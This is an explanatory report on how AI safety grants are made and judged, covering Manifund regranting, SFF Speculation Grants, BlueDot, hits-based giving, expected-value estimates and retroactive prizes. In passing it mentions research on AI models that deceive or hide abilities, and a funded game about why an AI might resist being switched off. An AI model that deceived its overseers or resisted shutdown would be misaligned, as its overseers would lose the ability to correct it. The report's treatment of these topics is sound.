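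In the first year, most of D's regrantors were busy, and a few spent much of their money in the last weeks of December. They offered more money than Manifund had, so it turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved. Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to get such busy people to spend much time looking for grants. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception and made nine grants.

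### What regrantors fund

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants since 2023, through which 22 regrantors gave $5.1 million to 201 projects. The latest complete cycle, from April 2025 to June 2026, had 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Half of them were for about $6,000 or less, while the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40% of the money.

Regrantors use their freedom in very different ways. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 of the 146 grants for a total of about $215,000, including $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo. Nanda gave almost as much, $200,000, in a single grant to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. He had asked Forethought to apply. A few small grants, including four totaling $1,150 for an experiment on reducing the need for sleep, had little to do with AI safety.

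By 1 November 2026, Manifund had handled $7.05 million in donations to about 167 projects that year. This total covers the whole platform, so much of it probably came from donors who aren't regrantors. For its 2026 regranting programme, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million, enough to start 15 proven regrantors on $200,000 each and 20 others on $50,000 each, with money left to reward good grants. It thought $2 million would fund 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each. Donors contribute 5% towards Manifund's costs.

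Abramovitch runs the Falcon Fund without a salary. According to Manifund, it is an animal welfare fund with a particular interest in how advanced AI will affect animals, so only some of its grants are relevant to AI safety. One idea is to write tests of whether AI models encourage harm to animals. By 29 September the fund had given $140,000 to five projects and was offering another $500,000.

The grantmaking.ai round used three Manifund regrantors, Abramovitch, Kidd and Gavin Leech, as reviewers, so it was closer to a small panel than to individual regranting. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, successful applicants could get $5,000 to $50,000 and didn't need a legal entity. The 33 grants averaged about $30,300. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, so at least 58 applications that a reviewer endorsed received no grant.

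### Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people, called Speculators, budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. All of the money comes from Tallinn. A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the application, although there is no deadline for a decision (SFF, 2025). More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant.

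The fund subtracts the early grant from whatever the S-Process later recommends. If our researcher gets $50,000 from a Speculator and the S-Process then recommends $100,000, the fund pays another $50,000. If it recommends only $30,000, the researcher keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

The S-Process also changes the Speculator's budget through what the fund calls an "impact future". The fund's example works like this:

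1. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. She has $150,000 left.
2. In the next round, the software works out how much the evaluators value that $50,000, compared with the best dollar Tallinn gives in the round. Suppose the average dollar to the institute is 66% as good. The grant is then worth $33,000. If Alice is also an evaluator, the software ignores her own curves.
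3. Tallinn chooses how much to put back into Speculators' budgets overall. Suppose he chooses three times the combined value of their grants. Alice gets 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.
4. Her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

At this rate, a grant pays for itself if its average dollar is at least a third as good as the best dollar in the round. Suppose Bob also approved $50,000, but the evaluators value his grant at only $11,000. He gets $33,000 back, so his budget shrinks by $17,000.

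Tallinn could instead fix the total in dollars, and then Alice and Bob would compete. If he kept the example's total of $132,000 and Bob's grant turned out to be as good as Alice's, each would get $66,000, and Alice's gain would fall from $49,000 to $16,000 even though her own grant was no worse.

The main weakness of this system is that the S-Process values a grant within months, often before the work has produced anything. Alice's budget therefore depends on how well she predicts the evaluators' opinions. She can fund a project they will dislike, but she'll have less to give next time. Over several years, this should shift money towards Speculators who agree with the evaluators, although regranting is supposed to fund projects a panel would miss.

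Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors", who can also make immediate grants on their own. It repays their budgets from the first money that the next round allocates to the same project. A commenter on Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) proposed extending repayment beyond any one platform. If a small funder gave $50,000 and Coefficient later gave the same group $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder. Repayment would reward small funders for going first, whereas now they may hold back from a project because Coefficient will probably fund it, which delays the project's start.

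### BlueDot as an alternative

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed over its career grants to BlueDot Impact rather than dividing the money among regrantors. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. These figures exclude its newer Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, for which BlueDot publishes no total.

BlueDot's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 and take five days on average. Its Career Transition Grants pay for a period of full-time work, are usually between $20,000 and $200,000, and take about 12 days. Earlier in 2026, BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* reported 84 of these grants totaling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each, so most of the 1,276 grants must be far below the average.

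An organisation can therefore be about as fast as a regrantor. It can also apply the same standard to everyone and replace an employee who leaves, whereas a regrantor who leaves takes their contacts and memory of past grants with them. But BlueDot has been making more than 120 grants a month, and only two of its roughly 20 staff have titles that suggest they choose grants, so it probably can't look closely at most grants.

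BlueDot also began as a training organisation, and some applicants will be people it taught. Its staff know these people's work, which helps them choose but may also make them too generous. BlueDot's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* describes staff approaching people to suggest they apply, and adds BlueDot's own community building to the list of things the grants can pay for. If BlueDot rejects a career changer, that person can no longer turn to Coefficient for a second opinion, whereas with 20 regrantors they could try another one.

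### The case for letting one person decide

The arguments that the Future Fund and Manifund make for regranting come down to four premises:

1. Some good projects are known to friends and colleagues before any foundation hears of them.
2. One person can decide quickly, and helping a project to start early is valuable.
3. Full-time grantmakers fund their best options first, so many people's first $100,000 will do more good than a professional's last $100,000.
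4. Bad grants do limited damage, because each regrantor controls little money.

There is good evidence that regrantors hear about projects early. Joel Becker, for example, found that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for a desk and access to AI models for a research project. In October 2023 Becker gave him $7,200, which let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A large foundation would probably never have heard about such a small need. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and has tested one of Anthropic's models for signs that its welfare might matter.

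But regrantors mostly have this kind of knowledge about people they know, so acting on it is hard to distinguish from favouritism. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gave $10,500 to a researcher he had mentored and still worked with. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to the centre's own publication, *AI Frontiers*, and became its editor-in-chief. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review he wrote as a Manifund employee, Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. A donor who admires Hendrycks's own projects can give to the centre directly, and the point of giving him a budget is to use his judgment of other people's work. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example, partly because the publication was only weeks old.

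A regrantor who has a conflict of interest with a recipient can pass the project to another regrantor. Becker did this with a biosecurity project in 2023, and Gavriel Kleinwaks looked into it and gave $41,700. Manifund also publishes regrantors' reasons for their grants, which sometimes mention ties to the recipient, so outsiders can at least complain. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private, which protected them from flattery and pestering but made favouritism harder to spot.

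Regrantors can be quick but often aren't. Over half of the Future Fund's regrantors hadn't made a grant after a few months, and most of D's waited until late in the year to grant their money. Staffed organisations can also be quick. BlueDot takes days, and Coefficient took 12 days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman. Speed is still a good argument for regranting in cases like that of Leach, who had another offer about to expire, if the regrantor is paying attention.

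The comparison between a first and a last $100,000 works only if regrantors find different projects. In Manifund's latest cycle, nearly two-thirds of the money went to projects that at least two regrantors supported. This includes cases where the second gift was tiny, but five regrantors funded Forethought and four funded Lightcone Infrastructure, both already so well known that a full-time grantmaker could easily have found them. Regrantors also waste effort if each evaluates the same project from scratch, but if they rely on each other to save time, they may all repeat one person's mistake.

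At least five Speculators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, are also evaluators at Lightcone Commons, so their grants are less independent of the panels than they look.

### When the most optimistic person decides

The premise that bad grants do limited damage is fine for projects that simply fail, since a failed $20,000 grant loses only $20,000. It is much less safe for projects that could do harm, such as research that helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner or a campaign that turns politicians against AI safety, because the harm can be far larger than the grant.

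Suppose 40 people can each fund a harmful project alone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it is good. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A committee of the same 40 people deciding by majority vote would almost never fund it. When many people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

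Regrantors have probably faced real cases of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, regranted $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new test of advanced AI models. Richardson worried that such tests speed up AI progress by giving companies something to train on. He couldn't tell whether this one would, because the proposal was confidential. He acknowledged that people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful, so it isn't clear that the grant was a mistake. But Aschenbrenner decided alone, so someone with Richardson's view would have had no vote.

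Impact futures might make this worse, as a commenter on SFF's announcement pointed out. A Speculator can lose the money they gave away but seems to face no further penalty if the project is harmful. Suppose 200 grants of $50,000 share $10 million of new budget. One of them is probably harmful, but has a 10% chance of looking as valuable to the evaluators as the other 199 combined. If that happens, its Speculator gets $5 million. For a Speculator who only wants a bigger budget, the gamble is worth $500,000 on average, ten times what it cost.

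Speculators presumably care about more than their budgets, and Tallinn doesn't have to follow the formula. The fund also expects Speculators to tell each other about their decisions, which gives others a chance to object. Screening also helps, and the Future Fund's staff stopped some grants that looked harmful, though they admitted they might also have stopped good ones when unsure. But stricter screening brings back some of the delay and second-guessing that regranting is supposed to avoid.

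### Timaeus and the other winners

Manifund's best evidence for regranting is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues their first research funding, about $143,000 for a six-month project. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, gave $100,000 of it, and the others joined after he explained his reasons. Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, shortly before Coefficient announced its $160 million grant.

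Manifund calculated what the regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 in regrants would be worth about $7.6 million. Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting in total, so it argued that this one grant had paid for the whole programme.

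The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | $7.6 million |
| Counting only the $108 million that Coefficient has firmly promised | $5.2 million |
| Crediting Timaeus with 10% of the grant | $3.8 million |
| Letting later funders take a 20% share in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $3.9 million |

The last row corrects what seems to be an error in Manifund's calculation, which doesn't account for early investors' stakes in a startup shrinking each time it sells new shares. Counting only the firm promise and using the smaller stakes lowers the value to about $2.6 million.

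A more basic problem is that the $160 million measures how much Coefficient is willing to spend on Resolution's research rather than the value of that research. Resolution is too new to have shown whether the research is worth the money. The calculation does suggest that Hubinger recognised a promising team before larger funders did, which is useful evidence about his judgment.

The regrants also weren't solely responsible for creating a $32 million organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and Richardson thinks the group would probably have got other funding without Manifund. Hoogland says the early money let his team start months sooner, and he is fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped with later fundraising. The regrants gave Timaeus a head start of a few months and somewhat better odds of survival, which is a good result for $143,000.

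Manifund's other successes vary in the same way. Its first $2,500 helped start Neuronpedia, whose software DeepMind and Anthropic now use to study AI models. Regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but only after other funders had given it $2 million. Manifund admits this case is less exciting.

Manifund picked these successes after seeing how its grants turned out, partly by asking an AI system to rank them. The seven winning projects received about $740,000, or 15% of all the money regranted, and the other 194 projects received the rest. Returns in this kind of giving may well be so uneven that a few winners justify all the other grants, but a programme that chose at random from promising applicants would also have some winners after three years. To show that regrantors choose well, Manifund would need to compare all their grants with similar projects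 they turned down.

The rest of the early grants are harder to judge. Aschenbrenner granted $400,000, about a fifth of the 2023 grant money, for computing and other costs for junior researchers working under Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher. That grant doesn't appear among the winners, but this may only mean that training researchers produces less visible results than founding an organisation.

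The early Speculation Grants were more scattered. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* lists 24 grants worth about $1.7 million from a programme that began in 2022 with about 20 people. A third of the grants, but only about 11% of the money, went to education, mostly in mathematics, including the Eugene Math Circle. Such grants might eventually help AI safety by producing talented researchers, but it would take many years to find out. The fund warned that individuals had chosen the grants, which might not match its own long-term vision.

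Richardson's review includes grants he thought were a poor fit for regranting as well as his favourites. His three favourites, Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and a survey of AI safety research, received about $189,000 from regrantors, while the three poor fits, Epoch, *AI Frontiers* and the French policy group SaferAI, received $550,000. Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be grants of $100,000 or more from one very busy regrantor to an established organisation that already had money. He thought other funders could have made these grants, though he didn't think they were bad. SaferAI is a partial exception, since Gleave said it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, which left it with few other funders to ask.

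## How a grant is justified

Chen objected that other funders could have made the largest regrants. He was questioning their counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A grantmaker also has to explain how the work would reduce risk, why the grantees can do it and what harm it might cause, and then compare the expected good per dollar with the funding bar.

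### The parts of a case

The explanation of how the work reduces risk usually has several steps. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026. It argued that regulators have the authority to test advanced AI models but lack the means to test for the right risks or compare results, so better independent tests should help them do their job. One step is weak because a government can close the institutions that would use the tests, and Founders Pledge treats that as a second gap to fill. Writing out the steps lets a grantmaker see which one is least certain and ask about it.

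A grantee's track record matters most when the steps are hard to check. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says one of the funder's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results. Max Harms, the sole manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, mostly agrees. His fund supports work on getting AI systems to help people oversee and correct them. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, he writes that he will often learn more from who an applicant is than from the application, since some applicants lie. But he thinks judging applicants this way gives well-known people too much money and makes the field insular. His ideal applicant is a relative outsider who was already interested in corrigibility before Harms announced any funding for it.

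A grant's counterfactual impact depends on what other funders would do. Suppose the researcher's $100,000 project would produce 300 units of good, and the funding bar is 2 units per $1,000, so the grant has to add at least 200 units. If the researcher had a 60% chance of getting the money elsewhere, the grant adds only 40% of the project's value, or 120 units. But it also saves the other funder $60,000 on average. If that funder's next grants produce 1.5 units per $1,000, the savings add 90 units, bringing the total to 210, just above the bar. If the other funder would waste the money, the total stays at 120, well below the bar.

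A grantmaker needs to assess other funders as well as applicants. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that when it funded a project that suited another funder, it was probably either providing the money only slightly sooner than the other funder would have or backing a project that the other funder had rejected for good reasons.

Two funders can also claim the same impact. *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, describes a forecasting tournament on existential risks that needed $572,000. The fund paid $200,000 and another donor paid $372,000. If neither share would have been enough alone, each donor can truthfully claim the whole tournament, and their claims add up to twice the good it did. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each donor adds over every order in which they could have joined. With two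 essential donors, only the second to join adds anything, so each gets half the credit on average. This shares credit more fairly afterwards, but a donor deciding whether to pay the last $200,000 should still ask what happens if they don't.

The possible harm from a grant is often that it could speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 for Princeton University to develop a benchmark (a standard test) for AI agents. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objected that at least two grants from the same call for proposals went to professors who were developing agents themselves. When the call opened, an Open Philanthropy staff member had acknowledged that better measurements might attract investment or help researchers improve models faster, but thought a shared understanding of what models can do was worth that risk. Harms is stricter.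 He is very averse to funding work that makes AI more capable, and moderately averse to funding work that a company like Anthropic would be eager to hire someone to do.

The last step is to compare the grant with the funder's bar. A funder should raise its bar when it has more good options and lower it when it has more money. Money saved now can also fund something better in a later year, so the bar depends partly on what the funder expects to find in future. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) discussed where Open Philanthropy should set its bar, given the choice between giving now and giving later.

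### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders also compare whole problems before they look at projects. Open Philanthropy's main criteria were importance, neglectedness and tractability, which have precise definitions that multiply into the value of an extra dollar:

- Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve.
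- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in spending that one extra dollar represents.

Let V be the good done, S the share of the problem solved, and R current spending. Then

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ dR/R) × (1/R)

The three factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

Suppose fully solving either of two problems would produce a million units of good, and a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.05% of either. The world spends $10 million a year on the first problem and $100 million on the second. A $100,000 grant increases spending on the first by 1%, so it produces 500 units, or 5 per $1,000. The same grant increases spending on the second by 0.1% and produces 50 units, or 0.5 per $1,000. If a funder requires at least 2 units per $1,000, only the first problem is worth funding,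 unless the second is at least four times as tractable as assumed.

Manifund's totals imply that spending on AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. By the same arithmetic, if importance and tractability had stayed the same, the next dollar would now do less than a third as much good. Either may have increased, since AI systems have become much more capable and researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in real models. A funder who wants to keep its old bar for grants needs a reason like these.

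Low funding can also be a sign that the work is harmful. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms argues that nearly all AI safety money goes to testing models, controlling them or studying their internal workings, while few people work directly on corrigibility. A commenter on the announcement thought that public work on corrigibility was strongly harmful in expectation, because humanity isn't on track to ensure that the people controlling a corrigible AI would use it well. If the commenter is right, even the small amount now spent on corrigibility is too much. The formula can account for this with a negative value for importance, but a grantmaker who looks only at how little others spend will miss the harm.

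### The argument for hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes. Open Philanthropy's 2016 argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A funder should do as much good as possible in expectation. A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.
2. A few enormous successes account for a large share of the good that philanthropy does, enough to make up for many failures.
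3. These successes often look unpromising beforehand, because an idea with strong evidence and wide support has usually found money already.
4. Philanthropists are well placed to back such ideas, since they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience.
5. Funders should therefore drop any rule that would have excluded the biggest successes, including rules that demand strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that convinces outsiders.

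A funder with hundreds of grants can accept the first premise more easily than a funder with three, who might well achieve nothing. The premise also assumes that the funder can estimate small chances of large benefits. Coefficient now says its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when the estimates favor a riskier one.

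Open Philanthropy supported the second premise with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which supporters credit with saving more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A list of famous successes doesn't show how many similar projects failed. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this and replied that each donor had been among the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue, so the examples didn't come from a huge pool. This reply doesn't account for any failed grants those same donors made.

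In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often hits occur and offered $1,500 to get it done. The hit rate matters because a funder who needs one grant in ten to succeed faces a very different task from one who needs one in a thousand.

The third premise is plausible but doesn't establish the conclusion, because most strange ideas may still be bad even if the best ideas look strange. The funder needs some other way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and Open Philanthropy relied on staff who knew a field deeply. The argument therefore replaces public evidence with private judgment, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

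Open Philanthropy applied this reasoning to conflicts of interest too. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism. He didn't want to bar friends from advising him or seeking grants, because he expected a few projects to do most of the good and thought his friends' ideas might be among them. Open Philanthropy promised to disclose relevant connections to its decision-makers and look for opposing views, but friendship could still make a bad idea easier to excuse.

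The current version of the argument is more cautious. Coefficient still doesn't require consensus, but it says it won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like. This makes it easier to tell later whether a grant has failed.

### Ten grants and one success

Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $100,000 each, again with a bar of 2 units per $1,000. Together, the grants have to produce at least 2,000 units.

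| Result | Grants | Units from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Small benefit | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| Near miss | 1 | 150 | 150 |
| Hit | 1 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| All grants | 10 | | 5,000 |

The funder did very well overall, with 5 units of value per $1,000. One grant supplied 94% of that value. The other nine each fell below the bar, and together they produced about a sixth of what it requires.

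Suppose that each of a skilled funder's grants has a 10% chance of being a hit like this, while each of an unskilled funder's grants has a 2% chance, which is too low to clear the bar. One failed grant is almost no evidence of which kind of funder made it, because the skilled funder's grants fail 90% of the time and the unskilled funder's fail 98%. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds equally likely should still think, after one failure, that there is a 48% chance the funder is skilled.

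Hits-based giving can excuse any single failure, but the excuse gets weaker as failures add up. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the funder is skilled falls to about 30%, and after fifty, to about 1%. A funder who justifies grants this way should therefore publish results for a whole set of grants, including the failures.

A failed grant can still reflect bad judgment if the reasoning was poor at the time. The grantmaker may have missed an obvious competitor or believed a false claim about the applicant's record. Reviewers can check for such mistakes without waiting for a major success.

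Harms uses the same theory to justify rejecting most middling applications, since he expects most of the benefit to come from a few exceptional projects. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that his first round had over 100 applicants asking for about $2.5 million, and that he gave $132,000 to eight of them. He thought many of the others also deserved money and advised them to apply through Lightcone Commons.

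### What a rough estimate can decide

An expected-value estimate multiplies the chance of each step by the value of the result. Funders rarely show their inputs, but Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives a simplified example from global health. A team wanted $350,000 to develop a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. For the scanner to matter, regulatory bodies have to confirm it is accurate, and national regulators have to use it where lead paint is a serious problem and reduce the amount of lead on the market.

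Coefficient estimated the chance that each step would succeed and concluded that the scanner project would reduce the worldwide harm from lead by 0.16% in expectation. It valued this reduction at about 23,000 years of healthy life, at a cost of roughly $15 per year of healthy life, well below its limit of about $50. The grant would still have passed if the estimated benefit had been three times too high, but not if it had been ten times too high.

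Coefficient says its methods are most developed in global health, and it gives no similar example for AI safety. Unlike the amount of lead in paint, the number of AI catastrophes a grant has prevented cannot be measured. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests that estimating the reduction in risk directly is probably too complicated and proposes studying intermediate steps instead. For example, a fellowship could compare the people it barely accepted with those it barely rejected.

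Our researcher wants $100,000 to develop a test for hidden abilities in AI models. In this invented estimate, the test has a 30% chance of working, and if it works, there is a 20% chance that a leading company adopts it. There is also a 50% chance that nobody else would have developed it in time. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance that the grant leads a company to use a test it otherwise wouldn't have had.

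The least certain input is how much the test would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the best guess is 10 in a million, and the funder will pay up to $500,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction.

| Reduction if a company uses the test | Expected reduction from the grant | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.03 in a million | $3.3 million |
| 10 in a million | 0.3 in a million | $333,000 |
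| 100 in a million | 3 in a million | $33,000 |

The grant passes on the best guess, fails badly if the guess is ten times too high, and is a bargain if it is ten times too low. If the funder treats all three figures as equally likely, the average is 37 in a million and the grant passes easily. But 90% of that average comes from the most optimistic figure, so the decision would rest mostly on a possibility the funder had little reason to include.

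The estimate is still useful for some decisions. If a second researcher has an equally good test and twice the chance of getting a company to adopt it, that researcher deserves the money first, however much the test reduces risk. A $20 million version of the first project with the same chance of success would fail even on the most optimistic figure. The funder can also calculate that the $100,000 grant passes only if the test would reduce the risk by at least 6.7 in a million, and then ask a few experts whether they think it would.

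Vague definitions can matter as much as uncertain numbers. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected to a question about improving the US government's competence on AI risk by 5%, because they thought current competence was so close to zero that a few dozen good explainer videos might achieve that. Two grantmakers who value the same 5% improvement differently may disagree only about what it means.

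### What funders write down

Open Philanthropy deliberately separated its real reasons for grants from its public ones. According to its 2016 post, staff argued for grants in internal documents, which other staff then adapted for publication. Karnofsky worried that grantmakers would otherwise avoid good grants that were hard to explain. This separation probably protected some unusual ideas, but a short description of what the money is for, like the one for the Princeton benchmark, doesn't show outsiders why the project was better than the alternatives.

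The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used to publish signed explanations for their grants, including their doubts, so readers could disagree with their reasoning. In the July 2021 report, Evan Hubinger called a $100,000 grant for a part-time doctorate "quite marginal" and listed ways it could turn out to be a mistake. He also backed a $10,000 competition to find better ways to measure happiness, though he said he had no strong positive case for it, because he trusted Dan Hendrycks, who would run it, and thought it could do little harm. Hendrycks didn't take the grant.

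The Long-Term Future Fund couldn't keep publishing detailed explanations of its grants. In November 2019 it published only short ones because its managers had run out of time. The July 2021 report, which covered 18 grants worth $982,469, came out substantially late, and by then Bergal had stopped requiring such reports. In April 2023 the fund was still reporting on grants from February 2022 (Bergal, 2023).

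On Manifund, anyone, including the applicant, can reply to a regrantor's published reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recipients and amounts but generally not the evaluators' reasons.

Bergal published less to save time and protect grantees' privacy. A researcher may not want future employers to read that a funder considered their degree a marginal investment. Publishing reasons can also make grantmakers less honest, especially because the fund showed its reports to grantees before publishing them.

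Published criteria also help applicants say what the funder wants to hear. Harms has written a lot about corrigibility, and he became suspicious of applicants who cited his work without seeming to understand it. He guessed that they had often used an AI system to decide what to write. He still thinks it is worth being open about his views.

These drawbacks are much smaller for large grants to organisations than for small grants to individuals. A few hours of writing is little work for a $10 million grant, and an organisation that receives this much should expect some public criticism. The public also has more reason to check large grants, because they can shape a whole field. Funders could reasonably publish signed reasons for large grants while reporting only totals and outcomes for grants to individuals. Current practice is closer to the reverse. Manifund's comments explain some very small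 grants in detail, while Coefficient has left several of its largest AI grants out of its database.

### Do grantmakers judge well?

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) is still the most detailed outside review of AI safety grants. Sempere looked at grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched online for each grantee's work and compared it with the grant's purpose, but contacted few people.

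| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The table leaves out another five grants, worth $195,000, where he saw a conflict of interest. Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. He didn't have enough information to judge six of the 23, so the share of successful grants could be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

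Sempere was a little disappointed, but thought this might be the right amount of risk for a fund seeking a few large successes. A commenter wondered instead whether so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table doesn't show who is right, because its categories don't measure the size of a success, and one grant in the top row could have done more good than the other 22 combined.

Even a clear success can be hard to value. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI safety. His next nine videos drew an average audience of 107,000, up from about 20,000, and Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. But nobody knew how many viewers became researchers or donors, or influenced what other people did.

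Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This supports Coefficient's preference for strong records, although experienced people may be more likely to publish work that a reviewer can find. Sempere's review didn't cover rejected applicants, so it can't show whether the managers chose better than chance.

For a second study, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of nine large grants. Some of them contradicted themselves. For five of the grants, five of the researchers had estimates from two methods, each with a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. In 9 of these 25 cases, the researcher's two ranges didn't overlap. Sempere recommends such quick comparisons for finding disagreements, but for important decisions prefers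 detailed models of how a grant would have its effect.

In a different kind of check in 2026, Harms sorted the applications himself and then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess 93 of them using a draft of his criteria. They agreed on whether the applicant was promising in 79% of cases. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because Harms had rejected about three-quarters of applicants at the start. Two reviewers who each rejected three-quarters at random would agree more than 60% of the time.

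After reconsidering, Harms sided with Claude on about 13% of the applications, so a second reader was useful, even if only because it made him look again. Claude wasn't fully independent, since it had his criteria and could sometimes see how he had replied to an applicant. It also liked two applications that Harms considered superficial attempts to flatter him.

Funders have published little about how their own grants turned out. One EA Funds grantmaker agreed that the organization should publish more reviews, but said it had commissioned some and been unhappy with the results. Critics have reviewed some grants themselves. *Review of past grants* examines a $100,000 grant from EA Funds to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about why an AI might resist being switched off. Almost two years later, the reviewer found no mention of the game online. This looks bad, but Sempere had assumed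 that some grantees with no online results had failed, and later learned that they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Coefficient asks its staff to forecast how likely each grant is to succeed and tracks the forecasts. Publishing scores for their accuracy would be valuable, because it could show whether grants given a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time, without embarrassing any one grantee. Coefficient's account of hits-based giving includes no such scores, and its examples are all from outside AI safety. They include several admitted disappointments, among them a pandemic preparedness campaign that failed to win most of the funding it sought, and successes in protein design, housing and animal welfare.

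### Paying after the work is done

A funder can avoid some of this forecasting by paying for results. Harms plans to spend about half of his fund on retroactive prizes for corrigibility research done in 2026. Winners don't have to apply, and good work can win more than once. By 1 November the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, and Harms hoped to pay more than $60,000 in December.

With a prize, Harms can read a finished paper instead of guessing whether its author will write one, and a single prize may encourage several people to try. But a prize can't change work that its winner finished before hearing about it. In that case, it helps only if it pays for the winner's next project or leads other researchers to expect similar prizes.

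Researchers also need an income while they work. An earlier contest for work on corrigibility and a related problem received 118 entries and gave 12 prizes, seven of them between $5,000 and $16,000 and the rest $1,000 each. The other 106 entries received nothing. Prizes may suit a salaried academic, but someone who needs $100,000 to leave their job can't rely on winning one. Harms also offers ordinary grants, typically $5,000 to $35,000, and hopes that prizes will support the work more fully once its value is clear.

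Impact certificates are meant to solve this by letting an investor pay the researcher up front in exchange for the right to some or all of any later prize. *Open Philanthropy*, a page from a wiki about *Astral Codex Ten*, includes Scott Alexander's description of a market that Manifund ran this way for an essay contest. A writer who thinks their essay has a 10% chance of winning $50,000 should value the prize at $5,000, while an investor who thinks the chance is 20% should value it at $10,000. Any price in between leaves both better off by their own estimates, and the writer gets the money immediately.

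Someone still has to predict which projects will succeed, but investors now do it with their own money. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's impact futures, this gives them a good reason to avoid projects that might fail, but not projects that might cause harm. Prize judges can refuse to reward reckless work, but it may already have caused harm by then.

Paying for work after it is done works best when the result is easy to recognise. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies help check each other's security under independent supervision. Judges can tell whether such an inspection took place much more easily than whether a theory has made AI safer. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more if other funders give twice as much. The fund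 will also consider ordinary grants to prepare for inspections, since the prize would come too late to pay for the preparation.

Prizes can also reward people who disagree with the funder. Harms has set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility, and told a commenter who considered the research harmful that a strong argument for that view could also win.

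## How the size of a grant is set

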